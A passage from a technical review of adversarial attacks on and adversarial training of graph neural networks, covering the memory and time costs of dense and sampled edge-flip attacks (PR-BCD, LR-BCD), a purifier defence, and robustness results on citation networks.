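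However, the particular leak that Gosch and colleagues found is absent here. Both kinds of smoothing apply only to the labelled nodes. Test nodes affect training through the features they pass to labelled nodes up to two links away, but the loss does not depend on whether the model classifies the test nodes correctly. Any inflation is probably smaller than with self-training.

The Cora experiments also showed that adversarial training without self-training could make a GCN less robust than normal training. Global adversarial training also lacks self-training, but the finding may not apply to it. The GCNs in the Cora experiments trained against a new PGD attack at each iteration, whereas Chen and colleagues used one fixed graph with a single flip per labelled node and measured success against one-flip attacks. Gosch and colleagues include the journal version in their list but did not rerun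 the method.

### When the graph really is fixed

Memorising the nodes may seem a sensible precaution when the graph does not change. For example, a library classifying a closed archive of papers already has every node it will need to classify.

If the graph was clean when the library saved its copy, the library does not need a robust GNN. It can run an ordinary one once, save the 2,708 labels in a table, and look them up from then on. Later changes to the graph cannot affect those labels, so adversarial training against evasion adds nothing. The remaining danger is that somebody altered the graph before the library copied it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore regard poisoning as the attack of interest in the transductive setting, and evasion as mainly relevant to the inductive one.

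Memorising the graph is no longer a legitimate defence once the graph can genuinely change. In a credit-scoring network, customers open accounts and form new connections every day. If a fraudster takes over an account, its new links may be the best evidence of the takeover. A system that restores last month's graph will discard those links and keep treating the account as honest, which is the over-robustness described earlier.

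Many real graphs fall somewhere in between. A published paper's reference list does not change, so an operator can compare it with a saved copy and undo any difference. But later papers will cite the published paper, and since Cora's links have no direction, each new citation changes that paper's neighbourhood. The operator cannot use the saved copy to tell which new citations are genuine, so the model itself has to be robust to false ones.

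## Where the memory and time go on a large graph

Chen et al. and Xu et al. tested their methods on graphs of a few thousand nodes, where even an inefficient program runs quickly. Citeseer has 3,312 nodes, so a table with an entry for every pair of nodes takes only 44 MB. The same table for a graph with two million nodes is far too large to fit in any graphics processor's memory.

### One value for every possible edge

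To run a GCN, a program needs only the edges that exist. It stores each one as two node numbers and a weight, and leaves out the zeros in the adjacency matrix. But most of the changes an attacker can make add new edges, so a dense attack stores a value for every possible pair of nodes, including those with no edge.

Geisler and colleagues calculated how much memory several graphs take up when stored as a full matrix, at 4 bytes per entry, and as a list of edges, at 20 bytes per edge (two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte weight). PubMed, arXiv and Papers100M are citation networks, and Products links Amazon products that customers buy together.

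| Graph | Nodes | Stored edges | Dense size | Sparse size | Dense ÷ sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 88,648 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB | 880 |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB | 4,900 |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 123,718,280 | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB | 9,700 |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 1,615,685,872 | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB | 1.5 million |

For arXiv, the calculation is

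$$169{,}343^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 114.71 \text{ GB}, \qquad 1{,}166{,}243 \times 20 \text{ bytes} = 23.32 \text{ MB}.$$

arXiv has 8.6 times as many nodes as PubMed, so its dense matrix is 74 times as large, while its list of edges is only 13 times as large. In an undirected graph, a program can store each pair once, which brings arXiv down to 57 GB. That halves the size once, whereas every doubling of the number of nodes multiplies it by four.

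A dense attack needs much more memory than the matrix alone. Geisler and colleagues put one on PubMed at around 20 GB, 13 times the size of the matrix, presumably because the attack also stores other tables of the same size, such as the flip values, their gradients and the normalised version of the altered graph. Extrapolating from smaller graphs, they estimate about 1 TB for a PGD attack on arXiv and an exabyte (a million terabytes) for Papers100M. The sampling attack PR-BCD needs about 4 GB on arXiv.

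It may seem that a program could ignore the absent edges until the attacker chooses one. But the attacker chooses by gradient, and absent edges have gradients too. Suppose that a GCN layer multiplies $\hat{A}$ by a matrix $M$, whose row $M_v$ holds the numbers that node $v$ passes to its neighbours. If $g_u$ holds the gradients of the loss with respect to node $u$'s output from that layer, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{A}_{uv}} = g_u \cdot M_v.$$

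The right-hand side does not require an edge between $u$ and $v$, so each of the 28.7 billion entries on arXiv can have its own gradient. The attacker cannot tell which gradients are large without computing them. Standard software computes gradients only for numbers it stores, so the usual way to get all of them is to store the full matrix.

Part of the memory use is also avoidable, because each entry in the formula takes a single dot product. A program could compute the entries in blocks, keep the largest and delete the rest. This would save memory but not time, because the program would still have to compute nearly 25,000 times as many entries as there are stored edges. Geisler and colleagues mention an earlier attack that saves memory by dividing up the graph, but its running time still grows with the square of the number of nodes. Saving memory is harder with PGD, because it must carry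 its flip values from one step to the next, although the projection sets many of them to zero.

### Twenty-one passes for one update

In normal training, each weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Gosch and colleagues run 20 attack steps before each update. Each step changes the graph and therefore the predictions, so it needs its own forward and backward pass. The update itself needs one more pair, which makes 21 pairs instead of one. The training loop of Xu and colleagues also takes 21 pairs per update.

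Gosch and colleagues also attack the validation nodes after every update to decide when to stop training, which takes about as many passes as the update itself. They train for at most 3,000 rounds, so the updates alone take up to 63,000 pairs of passes.

Adversarial training on images has a similar time overhead. With a ten-step attack, each update takes 11 forward-backward passes instead of one, although the attack's backward passes are somewhat faster because they can skip the gradients for the weights. But training on images has no comparable memory problem, because an image is already a dense table, with no absent pixels for an attacker to add. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, or 12 KB at 4 bytes each. The perturbation and its gradient each take up another 12 KB. On arXiv, a dense perturbation takes up 4,900 times as much memory as the graph.

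The extra passes are practical when each one takes little time and memory. With an attack that searches only a sample of node pairs, Gosch and colleagues trained on arXiv in less than 20 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per round, so 3,000 rounds take a little over eight hours. They estimate that the dense method of Xu and colleagues would need multiple terabytes for the same graph, so it would run out of memory before the number of passes became a problem.

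A dense greedy attack would take too long even with enough memory, because it recomputes all the gradients after every flip. A budget of 5% of arXiv's edges allows about 58,000 flips, so one attack would take about 58,000 dense gradient computations, compared with 20 for the short PGD attack. Adversarial training would repeat the attack before every update.

### Why an attack is hard to split into batches

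When adversarial training on images runs out of memory, the usual remedy is to process fewer images at a time, which works because the attack on one image does not depend on the others.

A node's prediction depends on its neighbourhood, which grows with every layer of the GNN. On Products, an average node has about 50 links. If no neighbourhoods overlapped, a one-layer GCN would draw on about 50 other nodes for each prediction, a two-layer GCN on about 2,600 and a three-layer GCN on about 130,000, or 5% of the graph. Real neighbourhoods overlap, which lowers these numbers, but a few nodes with very many links can raise them. Geisler and colleagues point out that a single node's neighbourhood may then cover a large fraction of the graph.

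Ordinary training avoids this by cutting the graph into pieces. *Adaptive Label Smoothing To Regularize Large-Scale Graph Training* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes several such methods. One of them, Cluster-GCN, sorts the nodes into closely linked groups and trains on a few groups at a time, as if they were a complete graph. Linked nodes often share a label, so a small batch may consist mostly of a few classes. When Zhou and colleagues trained on Products with two groups per batch, the model became overconfident and its loss on test nodes rose. With 32 groups per batch the problem was milder, but larger batches take more memory.

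An attacker could work through the same pieces one at a time, but could not add edges between them. Dividing arXiv into 100 equal pieces reduces the dense matrix to 11.5 MB per piece, but leaves out 99% of all node pairs. If the pieces are clusters of nodes that mostly share a label, the missing pairs include most of the possible links between classes, which tend to do the most damage. Checking every piece against every other piece would cover them, but the running time would be quadratic again.

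The shared budget causes a second problem. Dividing 58,000 flips equally gives each piece 580, but the most damaging attack might make thousands of flips in one piece where many nodes are close to the decision boundary. To find that out, the attacker has to compare possible flips across the whole graph, as PGD does in its projection. Attacking the pieces separately still produces an allowed graph, but probably a much less damaging one, and a model trained on such graphs may look more robust than it is.

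A defence can often work in batches even when an attack on it cannot, because the defence has no budget to divide between them. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) gives an example, a separate network called a purifier that tries to undo an attack before the graph reaches the classifier. For each edge, the purifier computes two embeddings of 512 numbers, one for each direction, and uses them to estimate the probability that the edge is genuine. This probability becomes the edge's new weight. The purifier repeats this up to five times, then passes the reweighted graph to an ordinary GNN.

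Within one round, an edge's score does not depend on the embeddings of other edges, so a program can score one batch of edges, keep the new weights, delete the embeddings and go on to the next batch. Lee and Park purified arXiv this way on a processor with 24 GB of memory.

An attacker who wants gradients has to work backwards from the final predictions through every score, and standard software keeps all the embeddings until it has done so. On arXiv, Lee and Park let the attacker search 3 million sampled pairs at a time, in addition to the graph's 1.16 million edges. With two embeddings per pair and five rounds, an attack on the purifier would have to store

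$$4.16 \text{ million} \times 2 \times 5 \times 512 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 85 \text{ GB}$$

for the embeddings alone, which is more than the 80 GB on their own processor. A dense attack would need about 46 GB for the embeddings on their 2,110-node version of Citeseer, and they call such attacks impractical even there.

Part of this barrier comes from the software, and an attacker could get around it. Geisler and colleagues fitted an attack on Products into memory by deleting intermediate results on the forward pass and recomputing them in chunks on the backward pass. This takes more time but still gives the gradient for the whole graph, and it should in principle work on the purifier's embeddings too. Lee and Park suggest that the large amount of memory an attacker needs could count as an advantage of their defence. It also limited their arXiv tests to flips chosen on an ordinary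 GCN, and tests of this kind made earlier defences look more robust than they were.

### The cost of smoothing adversarial training

The preprint on smoothing adversarial training gives no running times, so the estimates below are based on the method's steps rather than measurements on a large graph.

Softening the labels takes very little extra time or memory. Label smoothing changes only the targets in the loss, so the number of passes through the GNN stays the same. Smoothing distillation needs one more ordinary training run and a table of soft labels. If 10% of arXiv's nodes have labels, roughly the share that Chen and colleagues used, the table for its 40 classes takes 2.7 MB.

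Zhou and colleagues have used softened labels on graphs with up to 2.4 million nodes, including Products. Unlike Chen and colleagues' version, theirs learns how to distribute the softened part of the label among the classes. Before training, the method passes the known labels along the edges a few times to estimate which classes are common around each node. During training, it also learns a matrix with one entry for each pair of classes, which would be 1,600 numbers for arXiv. Zhou and colleagues wanted to reduce the overconfidence that small batches cause and did not test against attacks, so their work supports only the claim that softened labels are feasible at this size.

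Global adversarial training runs one attack for every labelled node. In the simplest implementation, each attack makes one forward and one backward pass over the whole graph. The table compares the total number of these forward-backward pairs with the number in the min-max training loop of Xu and colleagues. It assumes 200 updates for each of the two ordinary training runs, labels for 10% of the nodes on the larger graphs, and 1,000 rounds of the min-max loop on every graph.

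| Graph | Labelled nodes | Smoothing adversarial training | Min-max loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 267 | 700 | 21,000 |
| arXiv | 16,900 | 17,300 | 21,000 |
| Products | 244,900 | 245,300 | 21,000 |

On Cora, attacking each labelled node once takes about a thirtieth as many passes as the min-max loop. On arXiv the two take nearly the same number, and on Products the min-max loop takes far fewer because each of its attacks covers all the nodes at once. Gosch and colleagues criticise the spectral adversarial training of Li and colleagues for a similar reason, saying that running local attacks on one node after another is naive and computationally demanding.

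Memory use depends on the implementation. A program that computes the gradient for every entry of the adjacency matrix needs at least 115 GB on arXiv. It needs all of that memory even for the first attack, but it can reuse it for later ones, so the total does not grow with the number of labelled nodes.

Most of those gradients are unnecessary. In the preprint's experiments, FGA could only add or remove the target's own links. If the training attack has the same restriction, it needs only the target's row of the matrix, which has 169,343 entries and takes up 0.7 MB. Geisler and colleagues restrict their own attack in the same way when it targets a single node. Nettack does not need the full matrix either. According to Geisler and colleagues, the memory Nettack uses beyond that of the GNN grows with the number of flips, and its running time grows with the number of flips times the number of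 nodes.

Reusing work can also save a great deal of time. Global adversarial training attacks the same trained GCN on the same clean graph every time, so the rows $M_v$ in the gradient formula are identical for all targets and a program can compute them once. Each attack then consists mainly of one dot product per layer for every possible neighbour, plus a small correction because a new link changes the node degrees.

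For a two-layer GCN with 256 hidden features and 40 classes, that comes to about 300 multiplications per pair of nodes. With 16,900 targets and 169,343 possible neighbours for each, the total is about 850 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The timings of Gosch and colleagues imply roughly a quarter of a second per pass, so running a separate pass for each target would take more than an hour.

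The program can also process the labelled nodes in batches of 1,000, because each node has its own budget of one flip and nothing has to be compared across batches. It keeps the best flip for each node and deletes the other gradients. Choosing each flip separately makes the training weaker, since each attack ignores the flips chosen for other nodes. Choosing them together would make the training graph more damaging, but would require a search over the whole graph.

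Even in this form, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes if the labelled share stays at 10%. Products has about 600 billion pairs of a target and a possible neighbour, around 200 times as many as arXiv. This is still feasible, but the resulting training graph would differ very little from the clean one. One flip for each of the 244,900 labelled nodes would change 0.4% of the 62 million links in Products, compared with 0.6% on Pol.Blogs.

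## Searching a random sample of edges instead of all of them

Geisler and colleagues designed projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), an attack that avoids the terabyte of memory dense PGD would need on arXiv by keeping values for only a few million pairs at a time. It is named after an older technique for optimisation problems with too many variables to handle together, which adjusts one random block of variables at a time. PR-BCD also keeps the most promising pairs from each block, so it can build a good set of flips from many small samples.

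### PR-BCD step by step

As in PGD, each pair in the block has a value between 0 and 1, which is first a fractional flip and later a probability. The attack has six steps:

1. Draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random and give each a value close to 0.
2. Run the GNN on the graph with these fractional flips, compute the gradient of the attack loss for the $b$ values only, and move the values along it.
3. Project the values onto the budget as in PGD, by subtracting the same number from all of them if their total is too high.
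4. Keep the pairs with values above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block is above zero, drop the lowest values until half of the block is free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs, go back to the round with the highest loss, and fine-tune that block with smaller and smaller steps.
6. Turn the values into whole flips. The first candidate graph flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the highest values, and the others are random draws, as in PGD.

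If the block contained every pair and none were replaced, this would be essentially the PGD attack. The starting values are slightly above zero because software for sparse graphs may delete edges of weight zero, which would leave the attack with no gradient for them.

The four-node graph from the PGD example, with six pairs and a budget of one flip, shows how replacement works. Suppose the block holds two pairs, first 1–4 and 1–2. After a step of 0.2, the value of 1–4 is 0.51 and that of 1–2 is below zero, so the attack keeps 1–4 and replaces 1–2. Suppose the new pair is 2–4, the only flip that causes an error. The next step raises 1–4 to 0.88 and 2–4 to 0.70. Subtracting 0.29 from both brings the total down to 1 and leaves 0.59 and 0.41. Half of the block has to be freed for new pairs, so the attack drops 2–4. The gradient of 2–4 was almost twice that of 1–4, but 1–4 has the higher value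 only because it entered the block one round earlier.

A block much larger than the budget makes such mistakes less likely, because a new pair can then stay without displacing an older one. On arXiv, a budget of 5% of the edges allows about 58,000 flips, and Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million pairs. The block also has to be larger than the budget for the attacker to be able to use all the flips.

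### What the block adds to the cost

The pairs in the block pass through the GNN as extra edges. The attack therefore adds an amount of memory proportional to $b$, however many nodes the graph has, on top of what the GNN itself needs. Geisler and colleagues measured the total for a GCN:

| Graph | Block size | Share of all pairs | GPU memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 1,000,000 | 25% | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
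| PubMed | 2,500,000 | 1.3% | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| arXiv | 10,000,000 | 0.07% | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

On arXiv, the block contains more than eight times as many pairs as the graph has edges, so most of the GNN's computation during the attack is on edges that do not exist. On Products, 10 million pairs add only about 16% to the 62 million edges. But a three-layer GCN takes almost 30 GB to train on Products even without an attack, so the main obstacle is the GNN itself.

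### Greedy and multigraph versions

The greedy variant, GR-BCD, doesn't use fractional values. In each round, it draws a block, computes the gradients, and flips the pairs with the largest gradients. It spreads the budget evenly over the rounds, so with 500 rounds on arXiv, it makes about 117 of the 58,000 flips per round. This takes 500 gradient computations, while the dense greedy attack would need 58,000. The block can be smaller than the whole budget because it only has to be large enough for one round's flips.

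GR-BCD rarely undoes a flip, which is a drawback because better pairs may turn up after it has used that part of its budget. PR-BCD can lower a pair's value again when this happens. According to Geisler and colleagues, the drawback matters most when the attacker targets something other than a plain GCN or designs the attack for a particular defence.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PR-BCD to payment networks modelled as multigraphs, in which several edges can link the same two nodes, as when one account pays another repeatedly. The attacker rewires existing edges, so a dense attack needs a value for every combination of an edge and a node. For 10 million payments among a million accounts, it would need 10 trillion values. The adapted attack samples some of the edges and, for each one, only some of the nodes. With 100,000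 edges and 20 nodes for each, it would store 2 million values, regardless of the size of the network. The sample must still include at least as many edges as the budget allows the attacker to rewire.

### LR-BCD and its projection

PR-BCD limits only the total number of flips, so an attacker can replace most of a node's links and perhaps change its true class. Gosch and colleagues therefore added a limit on flips for each node, usually half its links, rounded down. The resulting attack, locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), differs from PR-BCD mainly in the projection.

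LR-BCD sorts the pairs by value and goes through them from the highest down. It keeps a pair's value if the budgets of the graph and of both nodes have enough room, and otherwise sets the value to zero. It stops when the next value no longer fits into the graph's budget. LR-BCD uses this procedure because subtracting one number from every value cannot enforce thousands of separate limits, and finding the nearest point that obeys them all is hard.

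Suppose the graph has a budget of 2, node 2 also has a budget of 2, and every other node has a budget of 1. The block contains five pairs:

| Pair | Value | Room in graph | Room at first node | Room at second node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Accept |
| 1–3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Reject: too little room at node 1 |
| 3–4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Accept |
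| 2–5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Accept |
| 4–5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Stop: too little room in graph |

The accepted values add up to 1.9. PR-BCD would have subtracted 0.18 from each of the five values and kept them all, giving node 1 a total of 1.34, above its limit of 1.

At the end of the attack, LR-BCD goes through the sorted list again, but counts each accepted pair as one whole flip. In the example, it accepts 1–2, rejects 1–3 because node 1 has no budget left, and accepts 3–4, which uses up the graph's budget. This step needs no random draws, and the resulting graph always stays within every limit.

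The method is fast but does not always find the best combination. Suppose every node has a budget of 1, and the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4 have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. LR-BCD flips 1–2, which rules out the other two, although their combined value is 1.6. The projection takes only about $b \log b$ operations, mostly for sorting, and its memory use is proportional to $b$ as long as the block has at least as many pairs as the graph has nodes.

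### How much of a large graph the search covers

arXiv has about 14.3 billion pairs of nodes. With a block of a million pairs, one round of the attack and the 20 rounds that Gosch and colleagues run before each weight update can cover the following shares of the graph:

$$\frac{10^6}{14.3 \times 10^9} \approx 0.007\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 10^6}{14.3 \times 10^9} \approx 0.14\%.$$

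The second figure is a maximum, since the attack keeps some pairs from round to round and may draw others twice. Tests of finished models can afford more rounds:

| Attack | Block size | Rounds with replacement | Maximum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, 20 rounds as in training | 1 million | 20 | 0.14% |
| arXiv, tests by Gosch and colleagues | 3 million | 400 | 8.4% |
| arXiv, tests by Geisler and colleagues | 10 million | 400 | 28% |
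| Products, tests by Geisler and colleagues | 10 million | 400 | 0.13% |

The attack can succeed despite low coverage because it does not need the single best flip. With a block of a million pairs, each arXiv node appears in about 12 of them, so over 20 rounds the attack tries up to 236 possible neighbours for an average node. The best of 236 random candidates would rank about 700th among the node's 169,342 possible neighbours. Missing the top 700 hardly matters if thousands of papers from other fields would mislead the model about this node, but if only ten would, the attack has about a 1.4% chance of trying one of them.

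Only about 80 of a million random node pairs on arXiv are existing edges, so over 20 rounds the attack considers removing at most about 1,600 of the graph's 1.17 million edges. A model trained against this attack therefore learns almost entirely from added edges.

Geisler and colleagues tested the effect of block size with a budget of 10% of the edges, 50 rounds with replacement and 250 rounds of fine-tuning. On small graphs, PR-BCD was about as strong as dense PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes stronger. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where more rounds could make the attack stronger. They take this as a sign that PR-BCD keeps harmful pairs, but extra rounds also slow adversarial training.

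Attacks on single nodes are better evidence that a small sample can be enough. In these attacks, PR-BCD samples only from the target's own possible links. On Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues sampled 2,500 of the 111 million possible neighbours per round and found 30 rounds sufficient, so the attack tried at most 0.07% of them. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, it still succeeded for around 90% of the targets against an undefended PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs. This success rate would be very unlikely if only a handful of nodes could mislead the model about each target.

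But a global attack has to divide its block among all nodes. Even a block of 10 million pairs on arXiv gives each node only about 118 candidates per round, compared with 2,500 for the single target on Papers100M.

### Comparison with dense attacks

Sampled attacks do at least as well as dense ones on small graphs. On Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for dense PGD. GR-BCD lowered it to 62.2%, compared with 64.1% for the dense greedy attack. When Geisler and colleagues applied the same flips to eight other models, some with defences, accuracy under PGD and PR-BCD never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points.

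Searching fewer pairs at a time can produce a stronger attack, because no method here is certain to find the worst graph and random replacement may help the search get away from a mediocre set of flips.

Ngo and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks on single nodes with one edge flip each. In the evasion setting, PR-BCD was the strongest attack they compared on both graphs. It changed a GCN's prediction for 32.1% of the targets on Cora and 34.5% on Citeseer, compared with 29.3% and 25.5% for PGD. As a poisoning attack, it reached 32.8% and 34.3%, slightly behind Nettack at 33.5% and 36.4%.

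These comparisons provide little evidence about large graphs. On Cora ML, a block of a million pairs is a quarter of all node pairs, and over 400 rounds the attack tries each pair dozens of times on average. The agreement with PGD shows that handling the pairs in blocks does little harm when the search eventually covers all of them. Running the same comparison on arXiv is infeasible with ordinary hardware.

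Every accuracy measured under these attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, since another allowed graph may lower it further. On Cora ML, PR-BCD reduces the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, but GR-BCD reduces it to 62.2% within the same budget. Using PR-BCD alone would overestimate the worst-case accuracy by at least 2.3 percentage points.

Certificates would give a lower bound on robustness, but Geisler and colleagues suspect that even an efficient form of randomised smoothing may be too slow on large graphs, because it needs predictions for many altered copies of the graph. They also warn that their attacks rely on gradients, so the results can be misleading when a model's output does not change smoothly with the graph's edges.

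### What a weak attack does to training

A model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks. In the averaging example, one link to a node that scores $-4$ flips the prediction. Suppose the sample misses that node, and the worst candidate in it scores $-2$. The attack then brings the average down only to

$$\frac{1+1+1-2}{4} = +0.25.$$

The prediction is still correct, so the training loss produces a much smaller update to the model. The model may finish training with a low loss under attack, but an attacker who finds the $-4$ node can still cause a wrong prediction with one edge.

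Repeated sampling partly makes up for the small size of each sample. With a block of a million pairs, 3,000 weight updates and 20 rounds before each update, the attacks could draw up to 60 billion pairs, about four times as many as arXiv has, so the search could reach nearly all of them during training. But the algorithm of Gosch and colleagues starts each attack from the clean graph, so a harmful pair found before one update is likely to be missing before the next. Saving the best pairs between updates, as Xu and colleagues did with their flip values, would take little memory.

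Gosch and colleagues adjust LR-BCD for the small number of training rounds by making its steps 20 times as large in training as in testing. They also test their models with 400 rounds instead of the 20 used in training, which matters because a test with the training attack could miss the same kinds of harmful edges that training missed.

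## Adversarial training tested on unseen nodes

An attack that fits in memory allowed Gosch and colleagues to test adversarial training on nodes absent from the training graph. For a GCN, adversarial training added little to the gains from self-training. The gains were much larger once they limited the number of edge flips at each node and replaced the GCN with a model that learns how to weight the edges.

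### A filter that training can adjust

GPRGNN is the model that had learned to ignore the edges in the transductive test. If row $i$ of $H$ holds the class scores that it computes from the features of node $i$ alone, its output is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the GCN formula, and multiplying by it $k$ times mixes the scores of nodes up to $k$ links apart. Gosch and colleagues set $K = 10$, so there are eleven coefficients $\gamma_k$. These can be negative, and training adjusts them along with the weights that produce $H$.

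Several older models are special cases with fixed coefficients. If $\gamma_0$ is 1 and the rest are zero, the model is an ordinary network that doesn't use the edges. A GCN layer has only the $\gamma_1$ term. APPNP, another GNN in the tests, uses all eleven terms with preset values: 0.1 for the node's own scores, 0.09 for one step, and less for each further step until the tenth, which gets the remaining 0.35.

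In the averaging example, one link to a node that scores $-4$ lowered a node's average from 1 to $-0.25$. A one-layer GCN outputs that average, so training can make it more robust only by changing the scores themselves. A model with $\gamma_0 = \gamma_1 = 0.5$ outputs

$$0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot (-0.25) = 0.375,$$

and the prediction stays correct. But the node's neighbours can now do less to correct a misleading score of its own. A class 1 node that scores $-2$ and has two neighbours at $+2$ has an average of 0.67, which a GCN classifies correctly, while the half-and-half model outputs $-0.67$. Adversarial training can look for the balance between these two kinds of error in GPRGNN, but not in a GCN.

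The coefficients define what signal processing calls a filter. For any graph, there are patterns of scores across the nodes that $\hat{A}$ only rescales, each by its own factor $\lambda$ between $-1$ and 1. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, linked nodes have similar values, and when it is negative, the values tend to switch sign along the edges. GPRGNN rescales each pattern by

$$g(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \lambda^k,$$

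and with enough terms this polynomial can approximate any filter. For a GCN layer, $g(\lambda)$ is always $\lambda$ times a constant. It preserves the smooth patterns best, whatever edges the attacker adds.

ChebNetII, the other flexible model in the tests, builds its filter from Chebyshev polynomials instead of plain powers. These start with $T_0 = I$ and $T_1 = L$, where $L$ is a normalised adjacency matrix without self-links, and continue with

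$$T_k = 2L\,T_{k-1} - T_{k-2},$$

so that $T_2 = 2L^2 - I$. Multiplying everything out gives a polynomial in $L$ again, so the range of possible filters is much the same. The advantage is in the fitting, because ChebNetII's construction reduces the large swings that polynomials of high degree can show near the ends of their range.

### A limit on the flips at each node

A flexible model trained against too powerful an attacker largely stops using the graph. Gosch and colleagues showed this on Karate Club, a small social network. When the attacker's changes were limited only across the whole graph, GPRGNN learned a filter that almost ignored the edges. When the changes were also limited at each node, GPRGNN still used the edges.

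The same thing happened on four citation networks. Without per-node limits, training left $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ large, $\gamma_4$ somewhat smaller and the odd coefficients close to zero. Gosch and colleagues interpret this as the model relying mainly on a node's own features, because two steps along the edges can lead back to the starting node. This is only roughly right for $\gamma_2$, because if every node has three links, a quarter of the two-step weight falls on the starting node and the rest falls on other nodes.

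A budget for the whole graph allows this because it is much larger than any one neighbourhood. On Cora ML, Gosch and colleagues put a budget of 5% of the edges at 798 changes, or 399 flips if each undirected edge is counted once, while most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. When they attacked a GCN on this graph with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes it caused the GCN to misclassify had gained more edges than they originally had. In the earlier experiments on synthetic graphs, flipping more edges than a node's degree usually changed its true class.

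Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, blame such changes for the poor results of adversarial training on graphs, since training still rewards the model for predicting the old label. They conclude that the method would need limits for each node or edge to work.

If all of a node's neighbours share its class, an attacker who stays within LR-BCD's limit (half the node's links, rounded down) cannot overturn their majority. With four such neighbours and two flips, the worst outcome is four links to the right class and two to a wrong one. But if only three of the four neighbours share its class, two flips can produce a tie, so the true class may still become doubtful. Gosch and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing the limit and leave it to experts on each application.

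The limit also protects the nodes that are normally easiest to attack. An attacker can make no flips at a node with one link, and only one flip at a node with two or three. The attacker can still influence such a node through its neighbours, but this rule accounts for part of a defence's score under LR-BCD. On Citeseer, with a budget of 25%, an undefended GCN classified 45.3% of test nodes correctly under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD, which has no per-node limit.

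### Results on four citation networks

For the inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues set aside 10% of the nodes for testing and removed them from the training graph. They used 20 labelled nodes per class for training, another 20 per class to decide when to stop training, and the rest as unlabelled training nodes. Self-training assigned pseudo-labels to the unlabelled nodes, which no longer leaks information about the test nodes because they are not in the training graph. The training attack had a budget of 20%. They then added the test nodes back to the graph and attacked each trained model directly.

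The budget in these tests is a share of the links of the attacked nodes, not of the whole graph. Their version of Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, so a budget of 25% comes to about 90 flips for 211 test nodes. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Training attack | No attack | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | None | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
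| Soft Median (a median-based defence) | None | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| ChebNetII | None | 73.1 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| ChebNetII | LR-BCD | 75.7 | 61.7 | 54.0 |
| GPRGNN | None | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

After the 90 flips, the undefended GCN correctly classifies about 56 fewer of the 211 test nodes, and the GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD about 8 fewer. Without an attack, this GPRGNN is also slightly more accurate than the GCN. Each version of GPRGNN does best against the attack it was trained on, although the difference is only 1.6 points under LR-BCD and 3.4 under PR-BCD.

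Kinds of flexibility other than a polynomial filter can also help. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, reached 59.8% under PR-BCD after training with that attack, compared with 43.8% for a GCN trained the same way. But GAT did slightly worse than the GCN when both were trained and tested with LR-BCD.

The rows with a training attack also include self-training, while the others do not, so the table overstates what the attack contributed. Gosch and colleagues tested self-training separately. These are GPRGNN's accuracies under LR-BCD at a budget of 25%:

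| Graph | Normal training | Self-training only | Self-training and LR-BCD | Gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 6.4 |
| Cora | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 2.4 |
| Cora ML | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 8.9 |
| PubMed | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 | 12.9 |

Self-training provides two thirds of the improvement over normal training on Citeseer, but on PubMed the attack used in training contributes more than self-training. When PR-BCD is both the training and the test attack, it contributes from 5.5 points on Cora to 18.0 on PubMed. For a GCN on Citeseer, training with LR-BCD adds only 1.7 points to self-training under the same attack.

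All these figures are averages over three random splits, and some of the gains are no larger than the uncertainty. The standard errors for both versions of GPRGNN are about 4 points on Citeseer and about 2 on Cora. The gain on PubMed is much clearer. In a second run on Citeseer, the GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD reached 64.6% at the same budget, compared with 70.1% in the first. That was still 4.9 points higher than GRAND, another defence that randomly masks features during training.

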